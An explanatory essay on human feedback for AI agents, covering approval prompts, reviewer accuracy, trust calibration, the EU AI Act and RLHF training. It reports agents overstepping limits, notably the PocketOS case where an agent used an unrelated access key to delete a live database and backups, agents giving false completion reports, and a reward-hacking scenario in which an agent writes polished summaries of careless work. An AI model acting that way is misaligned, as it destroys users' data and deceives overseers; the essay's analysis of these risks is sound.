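# Human Feedback in Building Trust in AI Agents and in Training Them

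## What is human feedback in an agent system, and what is it for?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and carrying them out with tools. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind that powers chatbots. The model reads the goal, picks an action such as running a command or opening a file, reads the result, and picks the next action. Human feedback is any judgement or correction by a person that decides what an agent may do or changes how it behaves later. Examples include clicking "allow", rewriting a line of code, and judging months later which of two finished attempts was better. People give this feedback partly to find out how far they can rely on an agent, and partly because AI developers need a signal the agent can learn from.

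Software developers were early to work with agents in large numbers. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31% of developers in the 2025 Stack Overflow Developer Survey said they used agents, as did 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026. Coding agents are also easy to follow step by step, because nearly everything they do leaves a written trace.

### An agent and its trajectory

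Suppose an engineer at a small company asks a coding agent to "clean up the customer database". The agent has a command line, a copy of the company's code and a login for the database. It lists the tables, counts the rows, and finds duplicate customer records and several tables that look abandoned. It then writes a plan, runs a few dozen commands and reports that the work is finished.

Definitions of an agent differ in how much involvement they allow the engineer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as any system that plans and acts autonomously, with tools, to accomplish a user's goals, and excludes tools that only auto-complete code. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines an autonomous agent more narrowly, as one that completes tasks without human intervention. It calls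 an arrangement in which people clarify, give feedback and take control when the stakes are high a "human-agent system". By this definition, the engineer and her agent form a human-agent system as soon as she answers its first question.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents, uses "agent" to mean the model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and runs its tool calls. The harness matters for feedback because it usually determines when the agent stops to ask for it.

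An agent's trajectory is the full record of its steps on one task: the actions, their results and the final state of the database. Anthropic treats the final state separately and calls it the "outcome". This distinction is useful because an agent's report can be wrong. A flight-booking agent can say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. Similarly, the engineer's agent may report that it removed 4,000 duplicates, but only a query on the table will show whether it did, and whether it also deleted the records of 300 real customers.

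### Feedback before, during and after the task

The engineer can limit the agent before she types anything, for instance by giving it a login that can read the database but not delete from it. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this a priori control. They interviewed 17 experienced developers and found this and three other forms of oversight: planning together with the agent, monitoring it in real time, and reviewing the result.

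**Clarifying the goal.** "Clean up" could mean merging duplicates, deleting customers who have not logged in for years, or dropping unused tables, so guessing is risky. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from Anthropic's own log in which a user asked the company's coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. Asking first would have settled which ones the user meant. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) sets out a workflow in which the agent reads the plan it intends to carry out, then asks about any unresolved choice with real consequences before starting the work that depends on it. However, each question interrupts the person.

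**Approving a plan.** The agent proposes to merge the duplicates, delete customers inactive for five years and drop four tables whose names begin with "tmp". The engineer strikes out the second item because the accounts department still needs those records. People seem to use this chance to object. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people rejected 39% of plans and 3% of requests to take a single action. Most single actions are probably routine, and rejecting a plan can be a way of asking for a small change, so the gap does not by itself prove that people are careless about single actions.

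A sound plan can still go wrong when an agent carries it out. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a developer's story of an agent told to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Its clean-up step followed folder links back to the originals and deleted about 48,000 of them. The story comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, so the details are hard to check. If it is accurate, the goal was clear and the mistake was in what one command did, so approving the plan would not have caught it.

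An approval prompt is a request for a person to allow or refuse a single action before the agent takes it. Here the agent shows the command that would drop the first "tmp" table and waits for an answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring approval for every irreversible action, such as deleting files, sending email or making purchases, but generally not for reading files or searching the web.

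A deletion at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, shows what the stop is for. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent there hit a credential problem in a test environment. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which relies largely on the founder's account, the agent found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of cloud storage that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The founder said that he had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, and that the hosting company's system deleted the data without asking for confirmation. The hosting company says it has since restored the data.

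Few users want a prompt at every step. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable autonomy for coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Vendors have also moved away from frequent prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most prompts in its coding agent with an automated check by default, in which a model allows or blocks each proposed action.

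**Interrupting.** The engineer watches the log, sees the row count falling much faster than she expected, and presses stop. The main difference from a prompt is that nobody asked her, so an interruption depends on her watching at the right moment, and nine seconds may be too short for that. The 203 developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, chose an unsuitable approach or changed more than they had requested.

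**Correcting.** She then rewrites the query so that it keeps the most recently used record of each duplicate pair. A correction contains more information than a refusal because it includes the right answer, but it takes her more effort. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) note this trade-off in their survey, *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*.

**Rating the result.** When the agent has finished, she gives the work four stars out of five. A single score for the whole trajectory is quick to give, but it doesn't show which of the forty commands led her to withhold the fifth star. She may also give feedback without meaning to. If she quietly restores one of the dropped tables the next morning, a system that observes her actions can infer that dropping it was a mistake. Zou and colleagues call this implicit feedback and warn that it is ambiguous, since she may have needed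 the table only for an afternoon.

**Comparing two trajectories.** Weeks later, the model's developer has two recorded attempts at the same clean-up. One agent made a backup and tested its query on ten rows before deleting anything, and the other deleted straight away and happened to get the same final table. A reviewer reads both records and picks the first. Developers can use many such choices to train a reward model, a model that predicts which output people would prefer.

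### Assurance and learning

These seven acts serve two purposes, assurance, in which a judgement decides what the agent may do now, and learning, in which it changes what the agent does later. The interruption in the example serves assurance, at least when she presses stop. The comparison of two old trajectories serves only learning, since both databases reached their final state long ago. Most of the other acts can serve either purpose or both.

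Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the overlap to separate traditions behind the phrase "human in the loop". In aviation, the human was an operator who had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it was a person who authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning, it was someone whose responses were used for further training. The user of an agent now has all three roles.

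When the engineer clicks "approve", she allows the command to run, and the agent deletes the first "tmp" table. This use of her feedback is assurance. The software also stores her request, the command and her answer. If the vendor trains on such records, her click becomes a label meaning that this command was acceptable in this situation, and later versions of the agent become more likely to propose similar commands, even though she was only thinking about allowing this one.

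Refusals, at least, are already reused in this way. Anthropic collected 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It used them to test its automated check and to tune the check's first stage, so a refusal that stopped one command also influenced which commands the check would block for other people. Whether a vendor also trains the model itself on a user's clicks depends on the vendor's data policy and the user's consent.

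Using the same feedback for assurance and training creates a difficulty even when the person pays full attention, because allowing an action is different from judging it to be good. The engineer might sensibly allow a slow, clumsy query because it can do no harm, but using that approval as a training label teaches the agent that clumsy queries are fine.

### Measuring a judgement

To measure how good a reviewer's judgement is, we compare it with a reference label, which is a verdict treated as correct. For the database, this label might come from two senior administrators who examine each action afterwards, with access to the backups and no deadline. They can also be wrong, and their errors will count against a reviewer who was right.

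In an invented example, an agent proposed 100 actions, of which 10 were bad and 90 acceptable according to the reference labels. Two reviewers, A and B, separately judged all 100.

| Reference label | Both flag it | Only A flags it | Only B flags it | Neither flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Acceptable | 3 | 6 | 15 | 66 | 90 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 17 | 68 | 100 |

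The catch rate is the share of truly bad actions that a reviewer flags. Reviewer A flags 5 + 1 = 6 of the 10, a catch rate of 60%, and reviewer B flags 7, or 70%. Some studies instead report the false-negative rate, the share of bad actions that the reviewer misses, which is 40% for A and 30% for B.

The false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that a reviewer wrongly flags. For A it is (3 + 6) / 90 = 10%, and for B it is (3 + 15) / 90 = 20%. B catches more bad actions but also interrupts more, so neither reviewer is better in every case. B's extra catch may be worth nine more false alarms if the bad actions are irreversible deletions, but it probably isn't if they are edits that the engineer can undo in a minute.

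Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates. A is right on 87 actions (6 bad ones flagged, 81 acceptable ones allowed), but someone who approved everything without reading would be right on 90, with a catch rate of zero.

Agreement is how often two judges give the same verdict. A and B both flag 8 actions and both leave 68 unflagged, so their agreement is 76%. High agreement doesn't establish that either judge is right. A and B let through the same two bad actions and flagged the same three acceptable ones, so both are wrong on 5 of the 76 actions they agree on.

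Agreement also looks impressive when bad actions are rare, because two people who approve nearly everything will mostly coincide. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement to expect by chance, the formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

A flags 15% of all actions and B flags 25%. If their verdicts were independent, both would flag an action 0.15 × 0.25 = 3.75% of the time and both would pass it 0.85 × 0.75 = 63.75% of the time, so *p*ₑ is 0.675. Kappa is then (0.76 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675), or about 0.26. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The reviewer who approves everything would agree with A on 85 actions, more than B does, but would have a kappa of 0.

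The catch rate is also hard to measure precisely when bad actions are rare. With only ten of them, one verdict changes the rate by ten percentage points. Even with the 52 in Anthropic's set, one verdict changes it by about two points.

### When the judgement is wrong

If A had been the only reviewer, four bad actions would have run. If the vendor then trained on the log, the 85 actions A approved would count as good examples, including the four bad ones, and the 15 A refused would count as bad examples, although 9 of them were acceptable. Even though A is right 87% of the time, most of the examples from A's refusals would be mislabeled.

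A reviewer who approves everything causes a different problem. The log shows a hundred acceptable actions in a row, which gives a manager good reason to widen the agent's access. Mitchell and colleagues describe how careless approval and training could reinforce each other. A tired overseer approves quickly and accepts any explanation that reads fluently. If training treats those approvals as success, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next careless approval more likely. They present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it. It requires no bad intent, only that people approve things they would reject after a proper look.

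## Why would people need to take part before an agent can be trusted?

Careless approvals can make an agent look safer than it is, but people who still insist on human reviewers give four reasons. Reviewers correct mistakes and settle what an unclear request meant. As they check more work, they build up evidence of how reliable the agent is. A person can answer for the outcome in a way that software can't. And people are more willing to use a system when they keep some control over it. These reasons often appear together, but they don't all support the same conclusion. For instance, people might accept an unreliable agent because they can adjust it.

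### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, roughly how reliably it does what its users need and how little harm it does when it fails. A colleague's praise could double the engineer's confidence in her database agent, but the agent would still delete as many real customers' records as before.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) also separates trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of following a system's advice or letting its output stand. The two are closely related, but a person can have one without the other. The engineer may trust the agent and still check every deletion because she would have to explain a loss to her boss.

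The usual source for the idea of calibrated trust is John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 review of trust in automation. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, so that people rely on the system more when it is more reliable. The engineer trusts the agent too much if she lets it run deletions that it often gets wrong, and too little if she spends an afternoon merging duplicates by hand when the agent does it better. Calibrating trust is therefore a different goal from increasing it, and a feature that makes users feel better about an agent can make their trust less calibrated.

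Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is correct most of the time. Even well-calibrated trust may not be enough for good decisions, since knowing that an agent is wrong one time in twenty is of limited use to someone who can't tell which time it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues, in an earlier study cited by He and colleagues, varied the confidence levels attached to an AI system's predictions and concluded that calibrating trust did not by itself improve the decisions people made with the system's help.

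### Correcting errors and settling unclear goals

The most direct argument for participation is that it improves the agent's work. Zou and colleagues say that current agents produce plausible falsehoods, and that people leave out context they take for granted when they give instructions. An agent that can ask what a person means by an instruction like "clean up" doesn't have to guess.

Zou and colleagues put the trade-off into a formula:

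*U* = *V* · *S* − *C*ₕ − *C*ₑ

Here *U* is the utility of the whole arrangement, *V* is the value of a successful task, *S* is the share of tasks that succeed, *C*ₕ is the cost of human effort and *C*ₑ is the cost of errors. The best amount of human involvement maximizes *U*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful clean-up is worth $200 and the agent succeeds 90% of the time without review. Errors cost an average of $80 per task, because the agent occasionally destroys records that the company can't recover. A review costs $25 of the engineer's time, raises the success rate to 96% and cuts the average error cost to $20. Utility is 200 × 0.90 − 80 = $100 without the review and 200 × 0.96 − 25 − 20 = $147 with it. But if the company has good backups, errors might cost only $5 per task without the review and $2 with it. Utility is then higher without the review, at $175 compared with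 $165.

Whether the formula favours involvement depends on how far the reviewer raises *S* and lowers *C*ₑ, which depends on the reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate. Zou and colleagues don't put measured values into the formula.

Zou and colleagues answer several objections to involving people. Supporters of full autonomy say that it saves labour, runs faster, scales easily and works around the clock. Zou and colleagues accept that autonomy lowers *C*ₕ, but they think it can raise *C*ₑ by more. Some object that people are slow, and they reply that an agent can do many subtasks alone and stop only at critical points, though they concede that this won't suit some time-critical uses. Others object to the expense, and they reply that in high-stakes work an accident or a lawsuit can cost far more than a reviewer's time.

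I expect sceptics to object most strongly that human feedback is noisy, biased and sometimes wrong, so agents might do better to learn from structured data or by practising against themselves.

Zou and colleagues argue that even imperfect feedback often contains knowledge of the situation that the model lacks, and that an agent without feedback may keep repeating its own biases. This argument is convincing when the feedback comes from the engineer, who knows what the accounts department needs, but weaker when it comes from a reviewer who knows no more about the task than the agent does.

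Zou and colleagues also expect the best level of human involvement to fall as agents improve. Their 2025 argument applies to a particular stage of development, and the best level may already be lower for some tasks.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude more firmly that risks to people rise with the control that people give up, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between branches of the program, then picks tools and their inputs, then decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They considered how rising levels affect fourteen values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, including how much help the system can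 give, but errors also cascade from one step to the next, and actions that look safe individually can combine into something harmful. Their analysis draws on literature and product descriptions, so it gives no rate of harm at any level.

They consider the opposing view that fully autonomous systems could teach us about human intelligence, offset human error or, in the form of artificial general intelligence, help with problems such as climate change. They reply that even such a system should remain under some human control.

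Their line is less clear in practice. They object to systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". An ordinary coding agent writes and runs its own code, so whether it crosses the line depends on its constraints, such as a login that can't delete anything. An engineer could respect the line by setting such constraints in advance, without approving any commands.

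In 1980, computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. People could catch it because they had a second source of information. Someone who approves an agent's command after reading only the agent's description of it doesn't have one.

### Testing whether involvement helps

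He and colleagues tested whether involving users improves an agent's work and calibrates their trust in it. Their 248 participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then, for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent first wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Three of its plans were sound and three were flawed.

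One group of participants could edit the agent's plan, a second could correct or replace each action during execution, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. At each stage, participants said whether they trusted the agent to produce a correct outcome. Their trust counted as calibrated at the planning stage if they trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating, and at the execution stage if they trusted a correct result or distrusted a wrong one.

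| What participants could do | Calibrated trust in the plan | Calibrated trust in the execution | Tasks executed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 51% | 66% | 54% |
| Correct actions | 50% | 65% | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 50% | 64% | 47% |
| Both | 50% | 65% | 56% |

The figures for trust in the execution leave out cases in which a participant's edits had made the plan worse.

Involvement did not improve calibration at either stage. The 50% for plans is exactly what someone would score by trusting every plan, since half of the agent's original plans were sound. Most participants seem to have done something close to that. In each group, 75% to 97% of participants had calibrated trust on the tasks with sound plans, compared with 3% to 27% on the tasks with flawed plans.

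The measure is a little strict for the credit card task. Its plan was imperfect, but the fully automatic agent still got the right result 78% of the time, so people had some reason to trust it. The currency task is a clearer test. Its plan combined two transactions into one step, the agent missed one of them, and no run with an unedited plan succeeded. Yet at least 80% of the participants who couldn't edit that plan trusted it.

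The effect on task success was mixed. Editing the plan raised success on the currency task from zero to 10–13%. On the alarm task, where the original plan was sound, editing lowered success from 89–95% to 75–82%. Correcting actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and raised success from 3–6% to 22–23%. Involvement also increased participants' workload.

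This supports a narrow version of the argument from error correction, in which people help when there is a mistake they can see and fix, and can do damage otherwise. A newer agent would make fewer mistakes and probably different ones. It might also write more persuasive plans, so it's hard to say whether calibration would improve or worsen. The participants were crowdworkers who handled imaginary money in a short session, and an engineer who knows her own database may do better.

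### Building up a record

A short session also can't test the idea that trust should come from experience. If the engineer checks fifty clean-ups and finds two bad ones, she can decide about the fifty-first using evidence she didn't have on the first day. This only works if she checks properly and the later tasks resemble the earlier ones. A good record on test data is weak evidence of how the agent will handle the live database, and a new version of the model may behave differently. It's also unclear how much an approval log can prove, because it may record quick clicks instead of checks.

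Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, in which the agent runs without any manual approval, in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased with experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, the stretches between the agent starting work and stopping, while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

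Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Consistent with this interpretation, the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The agent also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

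The study shows fairly clearly that reliance grows with use, but the reason is harder to tell. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may come from people who discovered a setting they would have preferred from the start. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would produce more interruptions. There may also be a selection effect, since people who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product. Users who had a serious failure early on, such as losing a database, may well have stopped.

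The figures can't show whether the trust is deserved, because the study has no reference labels to compare with the actions that users let through. Auto-approval would rise in the same way if the agent were reliable, if users had been lucky so far, or if they were tired of clicking. With a 9% interruption rate, users could be catching nearly every serious mistake or missing most of them.

Data from Anthropic's own staff come closer. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is the pattern we would expect if the trust were deserved. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the users worked for the company that makes it. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. That may be right, but Anthropic has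 a commercial interest in the conclusion, which is a reason to want outside measurements.

Experience with automatic assistants may not make people better judges of an agent. In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants with more of this experience trusted the agent more, but their trust in its execution was slightly less well calibrated (a weak correlation of about −0.2). Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to test and review. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it, so a reliable record would take longer to build.

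### Keeping some control

People may refuse to use a system that would serve them well. One form of this is what psychologists call "algorithm aversion", the tendency to avoid an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it makes fewer than people do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether giving people a little control would make them more willing to use an algorithm.

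In their first experiment, 288 participants predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. More accurate forecasts earned a bigger bonus. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule the model on 10 of the 20 students.

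A second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied how much people could adjust the model's forecasts. Of those who couldn't change them, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when people could adjust forecasts by up to 10 or up to 5 percentiles, and 68% when they could adjust them by up to 2. A limit of 2 percentiles is small compared with an average error of 17.5, but it raised the share about as much as the larger limits did.

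People who had a chance to adjust the model also forecast more accurately, mainly because more of them used it; their adjustments added little. In the second round of a third experiment, people who chose limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, not significantly different from the 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged. Those who chose to adjust freely were off by 20.3, and those who relied on their own forecasts by 24.5. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people often made the model's forecasts worse, but they accept this because being able to adjust the model gets people to use it.

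Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, and point to the everyday use of services such as Google Search and Netflix. This is compatible with evidence of aversion to algorithms. In earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues, most people chose the algorithm when they knew nothing about its performance, but became reluctant after seeing it make mistakes. The desire for control also extends to human forecasts. In a supplementary study, the option to adjust another person's forecasts raised the share of participants who chose to use them from 21% to 41%.

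For agents, these results support the claim that control increases acceptance, but not that it makes an agent more trustworthy, since the model was equally inaccurate however much control people had. Greater acceptance was good in the experiments because the model beat most people. With a worse system, the same small amount of control might persuade people to rely on something they should have rejected. The experiments also involved forecasts, where a bad adjustment costs a few cents or dollars, rather than decisions with more serious consequences, such as whether to let a program delete a database.

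### Someone to answer for the outcome

People can't discipline or sue an AI agent. Zou and colleagues note that existing law doesn't hold agents formally accountable, which makes it hard to decide whether the developer or the organisation using the agent is responsible for harm. A person who supervises the agent's work can often be held responsible, which gives an injured customer someone to turn to and the supervisor a reason to check the work.

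But accountability improves safety only if the responsible person could have prevented the harm. Suppose the engineer has to approve forty commands in two minutes, and one of them deletes the records of 300 real customers. Her name is on the approval, so the company knows whom to blame, but she had about three seconds to find the mistake. The people who set that pace or gave the agent its access had more influence over the result.

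The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for problems, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. These rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but probably not one that tidies a customer database.

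Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Its duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

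### Can oversight rules make a bad system look acceptable?

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, proposed laws and official guidance from several countries. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and Washington State allows some government uses of facial recognition if high-impact decisions receive meaningful human review. His survey also covered the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but not the final text.

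Green finds that these policies rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which policymakers rarely test. In his reading, the vast majority of research suggests that people can't do so reliably. If he is right, requiring human review doesn't remove the errors or biases that made an algorithm controversial, but it does make the algorithm easier to adopt, because the agency can point to the reviewer as a safeguard. When something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can shift the blame onto the official who had the final say. The accountability that Zou and colleagues count as an advantage would then protect the people with the most control over the system.

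Article 14 goes further than a rule that simply tells an official to make the final decision. It requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, and it names automation bias as a danger. The Act also has separate requirements for risk management, data quality and accuracy, so human oversight is not the public's only protection from a flawed system. However, Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and being aware of automation bias does not ensure that a person will resist it. Green had already noticed that policy documents that mention empirical research often express doubts about human oversight.

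Another possible reply is Zou and colleagues' point that fallible people still know things a model doesn't. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't justify approving a system just because they are. Anthropic argues against rules that would require people to approve every action. It thinks such rules would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that regulators should instead look at whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. This agrees with part of Green's objection, although Anthropic would benefit from lighter rules.

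Green would keep human oversight of government algorithms, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. If an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, adding a reviewer wouldn't make it acceptable. By the same principle, the engineer's company would test whether its reviewers catch bad deletions before counting their approval as a safeguard.

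## How does an agent learn from human feedback?

When the engineer refuses a command, she protects her database today, but her refusal affects next month's clean-up only if it changes the agent's model or the text the model reads before it acts. Training changes the model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next word or command. Researchers developed most methods for training models on human feedback using video games, simulated robots and chatbots. The same methods work for agents, but when a task takes hundreds of steps, it is much harder to tell which behaviour a person's verdict should change.

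### Imitating people

The most direct method is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on demonstrations, or recorded examples of people doing the task. For example, an engineer cleans up a database while software records her commands, and the developer trains the model to predict each command from everything that came before it. If the model gave only a 5% probability to her making a backup first, training raises that probability.

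In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They began by hiring about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and training OpenAI's GPT-3 model on about 13,000 prompts with such answers.

Imitation needs someone who can do the task well and has time to demonstrate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that people can recognise some behaviours that they can't demonstrate, such as the right movements for a robot with many joints. Demonstrations can also include habits that nobody wants the model to copy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes so that it can fix them,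 but should write code like the best examples in its training data. A careful expert also rarely gets into trouble, so recordings of her work contain few examples of how to recover. An agent that has just deleted the wrong database table may therefore be in a situation that no demonstration covered.

### Learning what people prefer

Picking the better of two attempts is often easier than producing a good one. Christiano and colleagues used such choices to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better clip in three to five seconds. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time in total, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

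People judged less than 1% of what the agent did. To cover the rest, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model, which gives each clip a number, the reward, and learns to give higher numbers to the clips that people prefer. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the rewards of two outputs, A and B, into the chance that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

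Here *r*ₐ and *r*ᵦ are the rewards of A and B, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal rewards each have a 50% chance.

Suppose a reviewer compares two recorded clean-ups of the customer database. In attempt A, the agent made a backup first, and the reward model gives the attempt a score of 1.2. In attempt B, the agent deleted records straight away, and the score is 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance that the reviewer prefers A is σ(0.8), or 0.69.

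Training then compares this prediction with the reviewer's choice. The loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction was, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the reviewer chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If she chose B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the loss, which widens the gap between the two rewards slightly if she chose A and narrows it by a larger amount if she chose B.

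The formula uses only the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same prediction as 1.2 and 0.4. A's higher reward means that A is probably better than B, but not that A is acceptable, since both attempts might have deleted real customers. This makes comparisons more useful for training an agent than for deciding whether to trust it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scale so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. That gives the scale a fixed point but still doesn't establish which outputs are safe.

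Reviewers also make mistakes, and the basic formula gives too much weight to obvious ones. If A's reward is 8 points higher than B's and a reviewer clicks on B by mistake, the loss is about 8, and that one click has a large effect on training. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a reviewer answers at random. The predicted chance of choosing B then never falls below 5%, so the loss from a wrong click never exceeds about 3.

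Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons more efficiently by asking contractors to rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, since a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. They used about 33,000 prompts for this stage. The contractors agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. Reward models correctly predicted 70% of the choices made by contractors whose judgements were not in their training data, so they were about as good at predicting a contractor's choice as another contractor would be. Agreement doesn't show that the choices were right, however, and a reward model also learns the mistakes that its labellers share.

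### Training with the reward model

Once the developer has a reward model, the agent can learn by reinforcement learning. The agent makes many attempts, and training makes those that earn higher rewards more likely. When the reward model supplies the rewards, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the version by Ouyang and colleagues, the model answered about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model's weights in small steps.

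Reinforcement learning can train an agent to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Suppose reviewers preferred clean-ups with clear summaries, and most of those clean-ups were also careful. The reward model may have learned to score the summary rather than the work. The agent can then earn a high reward by writing an excellent summary of a careless clean-up, a combination that was rare in the comparisons.

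To limit this, developers subtract a penalty when the agent moves away from its starting behaviour:

adjusted reward = *r* − β · ln(*p*_new / *p*_start)

Here *p*_new is the probability the agent now gives an output, *p*_start is the probability the model gave it before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an output has become 50 times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 50, or about 0.39. The average of this penalty over the agent's outputs is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty.

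According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the agent close to the kind of outputs that the reward model scores accurately, and to stop it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

The choice of β strongly affects what the agent learns. If the agent could produce only attempts A and B, and both were equally likely at the start, ideal training would lead it to choose A 69% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.4, and 99.97% with β = 0.1. A weak penalty therefore turns a modest preference into near certainty, which is good if the reward model is right and harmful if it isn't.

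Contractors preferred the answers of the largest version of InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and even a version with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters did better than GPT-3. The same contractors had supplied much of the training data, but people who had supplied none of it had similar preferences. GPT-3 is now very old, and answering a prompt is a much shorter task than cleaning up a database, but many later methods keep InstructGPT's basic design.

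### Removing the separate reward model

RLHF is complicated because the developer has to train a reward model and then sample new outputs throughout reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip both steps with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the agent's model directly on people's comparisons of outputs.

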